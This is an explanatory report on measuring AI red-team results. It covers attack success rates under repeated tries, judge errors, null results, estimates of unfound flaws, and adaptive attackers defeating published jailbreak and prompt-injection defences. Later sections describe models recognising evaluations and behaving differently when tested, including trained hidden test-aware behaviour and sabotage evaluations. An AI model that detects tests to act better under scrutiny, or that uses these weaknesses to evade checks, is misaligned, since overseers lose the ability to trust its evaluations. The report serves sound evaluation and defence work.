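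Repeated attempts can also succeed at a less random setting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to the same model at the default setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. No request succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, half succeeded at least once, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

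### Real curves are flatter than the formula

The formula uses the p of an individual goal, and substituting the average across goals can give a wrong result. The Gray Swan benchmark results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show the difference. The middle column below assumes that every goal has the reported single-try rate.

| Tries | Formula with p = 4.7% | Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 |
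|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap at 100 tries most likely arises because some goals are far harder than others. Attacks achieve the easy goals early, so further tries go mostly into goals with a p close to zero. A buyer who put the average into the formula would be much too pessimistic about this model, although 63% is still worrying.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread directly. They try each goal n times and fit a curve to the success probabilities. From the curve they get a number α, which is small when many goals are nearly immune. The share of goals still unachieved after a larger number of tries, N, is then approximately:

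(1 − ASR after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, if attacks have achieved 60% of goals after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share not achieved after 1,000 tries is 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the ASR would be 84%. The method assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. In the paper's tests, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries from 100 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

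Because the curves have different slopes, they can cross. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal between two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. One attack led by 64% to 32% under the original rules but trailed by 16% to 66% when both could collect at most five responses per goal. The new rules also reduced that attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. It may be impossible to say which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, without specifying the budget. A curve of ASR against the number of tries is therefore more useful than any single point on it.

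### Where the attack takes place

The attack conditions can matter as much as the number of tries. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated software through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

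The ASR of Opus 4.6 depends on the test conditions, which is why both 0% and 78.6% can be correct. The retailer should look for the result measured under conditions most like its own. Its agent reads documents from strangers and issues refunds, so it is not very similar to a coding assistant in a closed environment.

A buyer could not have ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on resistance to prompt injection from the documents available in spring 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, and in some cases it gave results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, covering connections to outside services. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 agent tasks.

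Safeguards are another condition to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one underlying model, of which Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic notes which version each test used, which is good practice because comparing one company's model without safeguards to another's product with them would mostly measure the effect of the safeguards.

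### How judge errors bias the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes it finds, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it counts as successes.

Let a be the true success rate, with one try per goal. A share a of the attacks succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a fail, but the judge still counts a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two gives the rate that the testers should expect to report:

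expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, half of all attacks truly succeed against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of the outcomes correctly for each. The error rates below reproduce their result for 1,000 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
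| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| Judge's TPR and FPR | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Real successes counted | 380 | 450 |
| Failures wrongly counted | 80 | 150 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

System B looks considerably worse, but only because the judge is more likely to count B's responses as successes. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and is equally accurate on both.

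Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on a language model, the rates were 64% and 36%. At least one of those rankings must be wrong, unless the judges were applying different definitions of success.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

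a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the table, this gives 0.50. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each system, because error rates measured on one system can be wrong for another. In the example above, applying System A's error rates to System B gives (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 0.73, which would widen a false gap of 0.14 to 0.23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with two models answering biology questions, where shared error rates made the more accurate model look less accurate, with apparent statistical confidence. That test used exam answers instead of attacks, but the arithmetic is the same.

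When a judge misses most failures and the measured rate is 0%, the formula can't recover the true rate, and only human labels can show what the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, a model acting as judge had a TPR of only about 0.2, measured across patterns of failure.

### How accurate judges are

Published estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels for 92.3% of responses in one dataset, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. JADES's developers created that dataset, which might have helped it, but JADES also ranked first on the other dataset.

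A judge can be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the responses it counts as successes. On the second dataset, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were real ones. Only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been 78% accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges, based on 6,642 human labels. One judge it tested, the HarmBench classifier, was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first dataset. In this paper, the classifier was 45% accurate on one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's, when guessing would give about 50%.

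The choice of responses probably explains much of the disagreement. In the *Coin Flip* study, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't describe how a judge performs across all responses. But an ASR counts flagged responses as successes, so errors among them matter most.

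Repeated tries make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, then over 50 tries it will report at least one success for 39.5% of goals (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) even if every try failed. *Coin Flip* found signs of this in an attack that generates many variations and keeps any that the judge accepts. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported ASR of those tested, but the lowest after correcting for the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

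The crudest judges count an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, even if it doesn't answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues used one on attacks that translated requests into less widely spoken languages, and it counted 96.0% of them as successful. The judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave a success rate of 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

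The experiment covered only three small models and 50 requests, and nobody checked the second judge's accuracy in this setting. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain a gap of 93 points.

### Test prompts that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the test prompts don't ask for anything harmful. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 prompts in 16 categories that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, so either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful.

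Chouldechova and colleagues found many prompts of the second kind. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. The borderline verdicts are debatable, since the policy also banned "facilitating" certain activities. Even so, given these findings, the earlier study's conclusion that models were especially vulnerable on political topics is unreliable.

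Including harmless prompts in a test can also give a less safe system a lower ASR than a safer one. Suppose 40 of 100 test prompts are harmless. A system that answers those 40 and refuses the 60 harmful ones responds correctly to every prompt, but its ASR is 40% because each answer counts as a successful attack. A system that refuses the 40 harmless prompts and complies with 20 of the harmful ones has an ASR of 20%.

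Comparisons between categories of harm have a related weakness, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories. If the refund agent resists 90% of attempts to obtain addresses and 60% of attempts to obtain refunds, the testers may have written better refund attacks.

### Comparing an agent before and after a fix

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they want to measure and choose quantities that can support the intended claim. Testers should also check that complying with each prompt would count as a failure. They should report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and correct the attack success rates where the judge's errors differ.

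Suppose the retailer announces that a new filter has cut the refund agent's ASR from 30% to 9%. If the first test allowed 20 tries per goal and the second only 5, the filter may have done nothing. If all the goals are equally difficult, an ASR of 30% over 20 tries implies a chance of success per try, p, of about 1.8%, and five tries at 1.8% give an ASR of about 9%.

To credit the filter with the improvement, the retailer would have to hold the rest of the test constant:

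| What to hold constant | How a change could produce a false improvement |
|---|---|
| The goals and their weights | The second test includes fewer easy refund frauds |
| The attackers' access, skill and time | Two specialists run the first test and a junior employee runs the second |
| The rest of the agent: model, prompts, tools and settings | A supplier's update arrives in the same week as the filter |
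| The success criterion | A promised refund counts in the first test, but only a completed payment counts in the second |
| The number of tries, the stopping rule and the way of counting | The first rate is per goal and the second is per attempt |
| The judge, its instructions and its threshold for success | A new version of the judge is stricter |

Even with the same judge, the two rates may not be comparable, because the filter may change how the agent writes. If the agent starts adding polite warnings to its answers, the judge may mistake compliance for refusal. Someone therefore needs to label a sample of responses from both versions. The testers should also rerun the honest requests, as they would after any repair.

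A test can also stop being valid when it is repeated unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a development team that adds a benchmark to a new version's training data without the testers' knowledge, so the second score partly measures memory. If the retailer's engineers built the filter from the attacks in the first test, a rerun shows that those attacks no longer work but little about new ones. Attackers adapt to a fix, so the retailer should keep the attackers' resources constant between tests but let them change their wording.

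Some published comparisons come reasonably close to this standard. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an ASR on a Gray Swan test of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, with 15 attempts allowed for each. Because the tester and the number of attempts match, a real improvement on those attacks is plausible.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% also came from Gray Swan, with 15 attempts allowed, but it can be compared with the 2.0% only if the attacks, scenarios, safeguards and judge matched as well. If Astra faced a harder selection of attacks, it could be the more robust model and still have the higher rate.

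None of this applies when a red team only needs to show that a flaw exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. If the payment log shows a $40 refund for goods that were never returned, the retailer has a weakness to fix, no matter how many tries it took or how unusual the wording was. The retailer needs a valid rate only to say how common such refunds are, or that there are fewer of them than before.

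## What a test that finds nothing can prove

Suppose the retailer's testers send the refund agent 520 attacks and none succeeds. This null result is an attack success rate of 0%, but the agent might still fail on the next attack. The retailer therefore needs to know which failure rates the result makes unlikely.

### The rule of three

The agent survives n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that any one of them succeeds. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Solving for p gives:

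p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 520 attacks without a failure, the bound is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 attempts.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a system that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass a test of that size 59% of the time (0.999^520). Kaur calls this false certification. The table gives the chance of a clean result for other test sizes and failure rates.

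| Independent attacks | System fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 matters to the retailer because the fraud ring has thousands of accounts, and 1,000 attempts would give it about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refund. Testers would need 2,995 attacks to bring the chance of passing an agent that fails this often below 5%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have at least 299, which is enough to meet the same standard for a system that fails once in 100 tries.

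All these figures hold only if the judge notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. The figures also apply to one system at a time, and showing that a new version is better than the old one is harder. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test that finds no failures can therefore be decent evidence that an agent rarely fails on such prompts without showing reliably that it has improved.

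### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to work out how far the retailer should change its mind, because a confidence bound doesn't measure that. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Suppose the retailer regards a 1% failure rate as unsafe and 0.5% as acceptable, and thinks the two equally likely. After 520 clean attacks the ratio is:

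(0.99 ÷ 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.073

The probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. The clean result is strong evidence because an agent with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times.

Now suppose the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. Both kinds of agent would probably pass the same 520 attacks, so the retailer learns very little from them.

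| Unsafe failure rate (half of it is acceptable) | Clean attacks needed to cut the odds by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the agent is unsafe are even before the test, the retailer should release it only after those odds have fallen by a factor of 100. Achieving this through testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. For example, a test of 100,000 attacks that finds nothing can't even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the test further. For the retailer, this might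 be a proof that the payment tool enforces its limit.

Comparing against half the unsafe rate is a convention, and the choice affects the result. If the retailer would accept only an agent that never fails, the ratio for an unsafe rate of 0.1% after 520 unsuccessful attacks is 0.59 instead of 0.77.

Kaur also compares how far a clean result and a single failure shift the odds. With 520 prompts, the clean result shifts them more only if the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks, which it partly is. But at the 1% rate, one failure in 520 would itself favour the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe agent should have failed more often. Whichever way it shifts the odds, one confirmed wrongful refund means there is a flaw to fix.

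### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

Sending more prompts is an inefficient way to learn about rare failures. A skilled team that adapts its attacks may learn more from each attempt, provided its methods work much better on unsafe systems than on acceptable ones.

Write q₁ for the probability that the team breaks an unsafe agent, and q₀ for the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is:

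(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Kaur works through two invented cases. In both, the team breaks nine out of ten unsafe agents. The last two columns are calculated from a 50% chance, before the test, that the agent is unsafe.

| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio after one null result | Chance the agent is unsafe | After five null results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9 | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 ÷ 0.15 = 2/3 | 40% | 12% |

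When q₀ is 0.1, one null result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure in a fixed test for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% rate. When q₀ is 0.85, five null results together provide slightly less evidence than one does at 0.1, because a team that breaks nearly every agent, whatever its type, usually fails through bad luck.

A team could "break" an acceptable agent 85% of the time if the testers' brief counts any unauthorised discount code as a success and the retailer doesn't mind a very persistent customer getting one. Almost every agent would then fail at some point, including those that never pay a wrongful refund. A red-team supplier that advertises a 90% success rate is giving only q₁ at best, and the retailer can't interpret a null result without some idea of q₀.

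To measure q₁, the testers need a positive control, meaning a system known to be unsafe. The retailer could prepare a copy of the refund agent with its old, faulty payment tool and ask several teams to attack it without telling them about the fault. If nine teams in ten break it, q₁ is roughly 0.9 for faults of that kind. If none does, their null result on the real agent provides no evidence that it is safe. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable, but a cautious upper estimate is enough to avoid overstating the evidence.

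According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests catch these models. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, so a control is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real danger.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers found the grader hard to tune without confirmed sabotage to calibrate it on, and relied on human review. A model deliberately trained to sabotage would have given them examples for calibration.

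### Correlated attacks

The 520 attacks are unlikely to be 520 independent trials. Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate variations of each, and an agent that resists one version will probably resist its close relatives. The standard correction divides the number of attacks by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of attacks in a family, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 attacks provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

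Putting 153 into the rule of three raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only rough, and recommends a model in which each family has its own failure rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.2% for the same m and ρ, which is still about double the original.

Testers could estimate how much their attacks overlap from how they built them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for jailbreaks by comparing the components of each candidate. If all the candidates use exactly the same components, the effective sample size it calculates is one, however many candidates there are.

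Repeated runs cause a similar problem. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt. About half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, but Anthropic didn't report how many of all 1,640 responses were. A reader therefore can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

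An adaptive campaign is an extreme case of correlated attempts. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, and all 100 messages may have pursued the same mistaken idea. A second independent trial has to start over, with a different tester or random seed and no notes from the first.

Suppose five experts each run a campaign of 100 messages, and every message fails. Treating the messages as 500 separate trials would give a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the chance that a message succeeds. If each campaign counts as one trial instead, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns with no successes.

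This is consistent with the very small probability in the table for the 0.9/0.1 team. Five null results nearly rule out an agent that the team would break nine times in ten, but an agent that it would break three times in ten still has a 17% chance of passing all five (0.7⁵). A likelihood ratio compares only the two possibilities the retailer has specified, so the retailer should also check some in between.

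### From test inputs to real use

A bound on failures in a test does not carry over to use because, as Kaur argues, the failures could all come from a kind of input that is very rare in the test and very common in use. If all 520 attacks came through the chat window, an agent that obeys every altered courier's letter would pass, even though an outsider who wants to divert refunds will send only altered letters.

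Some assumption has to link the failure rate in the test to the rate in use. It could be a limit on how much more common any input is in use than in the test. If no input is more than ten times as common, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. The retailer could make a reasonable guess at this limit for honest customers by comparing the test with its conversation logs. There is no sensible limit for attackers, because a fraudster who finds one wording that works can send it every time, and the test may not have included it.

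Kaur measured how much benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and the 400 prompts of HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur used one method to compare the words in the prompts and another, which relied on a neural network, to compare their meaning.

| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
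| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. User queries may not be very similar to one another either, since people ask chatbots about almost everything, but the benchmark prompts also differed from them on two other measures of distance.

This gap is real but unsurprising, since a set of harmful requests ought to look different from requests for recipes. As Kaur acknowledges, it doesn't show that the benchmarks are far from what real attackers send. Checking how close they are would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur couldn't find and considers a higher priority than bigger benchmarks. Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar results, because an agent may resist one wording and give in to another that differs by a few words.

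The retailer can judge the test's coverage better than an academic researcher can, because it can check whether the test includes anything like the attempted refund frauds in its own records. Those records do not include frauds that nobody noticed.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Most red-team exercises find vulnerabilities, and the retailer then wants to know how many remain. Two independent teams can estimate this using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

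Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in the refund agent and team B finds 15, of which 5 are also on team A's list. Team B has found 5 of team A's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so the estimate is that another 30 remain.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate the defects left after an inspection since Eick and colleagues introduced it to the field in 1992. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical citations, gives Chapman's version of the formula. This version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, so the estimated total is 21 × 16 ÷ 6 − 1 = 55 flaws. With so few shared flaws, the estimate is imprecise. The usual 95% interval runs from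 about 27 to 83, so the number still unfound could be from none to more than 50.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that AI systems easily break.

| Assumption | How it might fail for the refund agent | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The teams work independently | Both start from the same public list of attacks, or use the same model to write new ones | Too low |
| All flaws are equally easy to find | One argument works every time, another once in 50 runs | Too low |
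| Testers can tell when two finds are the same flaw | The teams describe one weakness in different words | Too high |
| The flaws stay the same | The supplier updates the model between the two tests | Too high |

If some flaws are much easier to find than others, the formula's estimate can be far too low. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, including 10 obvious ones that every team finds, and each team has a 10% chance of finding any one of the other 90. Each team will find about 19 flaws, and about 11 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 33. The teams have found 27 between them, so the retailer would expect about 6 more when 73 remain.

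Flaws can plausibly differ this much in how easy they are to find. The security company Snyk (2026) had AI models scan the same code five times with identical instructions. Of 161 findings that were not on Snyk's own reference list, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 appeared in all five. If every finding had been equally likely to turn up, there would not have been so many at both extremes. Some of the 161 may be false alarms, and Snyk sells a competing scanner, but neither would make the real flaws equally easy to find.

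Another problem specific to AI behaviour is deciding whether two teams have found the same flaw. Two memory errors on different lines of code are clearly separate, but a sob story about a broken toy and one about a late birthday present could exploit one weakness or two. If the teams recognise only three of their five shared flaws, the simple estimate rises from 60 to 100. Ecologists similarly overestimate a population when an error in genetic identification makes one animal look like two, because the second "animal" never turns up again.

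Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a more elaborate version of the method by estimating how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all its logs, in runs where the true number was known. Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that carried two of the logs. When Theodoro combined these logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs whose data failed integrity checks.) With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both logs.

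Two red teams with the same tools are like those two logs, since each will miss much of what the other misses. In Theodoro's simulations, some violations of the assumptions left no visible sign in the output. In one case the interval was barely wider than usual, even though it contained the true number only 19% of the time. The retailer therefore has to judge independence from how the teams worked.

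The teams should have the same scope but different methods. If one tests only the chat window and the other only the payment tool, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team could have found, such as those in a part of the system that was off limits to both. A small overlap between two teams with the same scope is therefore a useful warning that many flaws remain unfound, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few remain.

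### Models that recognise tests

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Many models can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

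Scores for how well models spot tests depend partly on the collection of real conversations used. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, so some apparent skill at spotting tests may be a reaction to writing style. They also measured only whether models can spot tests when asked. A model that can do so might never consider the question unprompted, or might consider it and behave as usual.

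A model's statements about being tested are poor evidence of what it can recognise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which spent three working days looking for sabotage of safety research and found none.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

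Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests, even though it mentioned them least often. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate of unprompted mentions for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors, so the downward trend has not continued in every later model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance.

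The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This would be expected if it had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test, but suppressing the features may also have had other effects.

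In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in real use. They removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, but its use of the style still differed by 7 percentage points between the two settings. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. This shows that checking a model's words can miss such behaviour, but not that ordinary models behave this way, because the researchers trained these models to do so.

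However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Li and colleagues add that a model may even behave worse in a test because it sees that nothing real is at stake, in which case a null result would understate the model's safety.

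Testers have responded to this uncertainty differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Opus 4.6 but saw the model mention testing often. It gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic similarly withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios as tests (Willison, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute published its null result with the recognition rates. The institute's approach seems more useful when a tester can measure recognition well, because readers can then decide how much to discount the result.

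A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose the retailer thinks an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising this kind of test and behaving well. An unsafe model would then produce a clean result at least half the time. Even if a safe model always passed, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe could not fall below 0.5. Starting from even odds, the retailer would have to leave at least a one-in-three chance that the model is unsafe, however many attacks of the same kind the testers sent. Kaur makes the general point that if one decision by the model governs its behaviour in every trial, testers can learn no more from all the trials than from that decision.

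A positive control doesn't solve this problem if the real model recognises the test and the control model doesn't. The testers would measure a high q₁ on the control and then give too much weight to a null result on the real model.

More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues built a simulated coding assistant that copied the tools and request patterns of a real product, Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, the best model they tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to the models than real use did, partly because opportunities for sabotage are themselves unusual.

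The refund agent's testers have an easier job. Most of this research concerns harm a model might do on its own initiative, which is rare in real use, but shops deal with attempted refund fraud every day. The testers could take real conversations from the retailer's logs, remove the personal details, and replace one honest claim in each with a false one. The conversations would then contain few clues that the model was being tested.

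## Why systems that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt

Even a large, realistic and independent set of test attacks has a serious weakness if the attacks don't change when they fail, because real attackers adapt. If the refund agent rejects a story about a lost parcel, a dishonest customer can read the refusal and come back with a better story. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed test, and other researchers have then broken them with attacks designed to defeat them.

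### The strongest attacker in the threat model

Robustness depends on the worst case the threat model allows, but a fixed set of 520 attacks shows only the worst result among those 520. How close that result is to the true worst case depends on how hard someone searched for attacks that work against this agent, and if the attacks come from a public list, nobody did that search.

A combination lock shows how much feedback helps a search. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, so a list of 50 guesses written in advance has a 5% chance of including the right one. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is correct, a thief needs at most 30 tries. An AI agent's replies can give an attacker similar feedback. For example, a refusal that mentions a missing delivery date shows the attacker what to supply next.

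An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agents against prompt injection, notes that "adaptive" has two meanings. In machine learning, it usually means that the attacker knows how the defence works, while in computer security it means that the attacker refines the attack over repeated attempts. A former employee of the retailer might know how its filter works, a patient customer can make repeated attempts, and the strongest attacker can do both.

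The threat model still limits what defenders must assume about attackers. The retailer need not assume that a dishonest customer can read the model's internal parameters. But security researchers generally assume that attackers know the design of the defence, because a defence that depends on a secret design can fail as soon as one person reveals it. This rule goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

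### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers learned this with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, leading conferences accepted many defences against such alterations, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. The defences had passed their designers' tests because those tests used attacks that weren't tailored to the defence.

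Researchers concluded that testers should assume the attacker knows the defence, adapt the attack to it, and avoid artificially limiting the attacker's computing budget. They also found that training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier at every training step worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

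Image researchers had reliable automated attacks that took little compute. Language models have no equivalent, and the study argues that this is partly why their defenders went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. It judges adaptive testing to be worse for language models than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences, tested again

The best-known evidence is an October 2025 study in which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used extra instructions in the prompt, extra training, separate filter models, or checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked each one with automated methods, human competitors or both, and achieved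 success rates above 90% against most of them.

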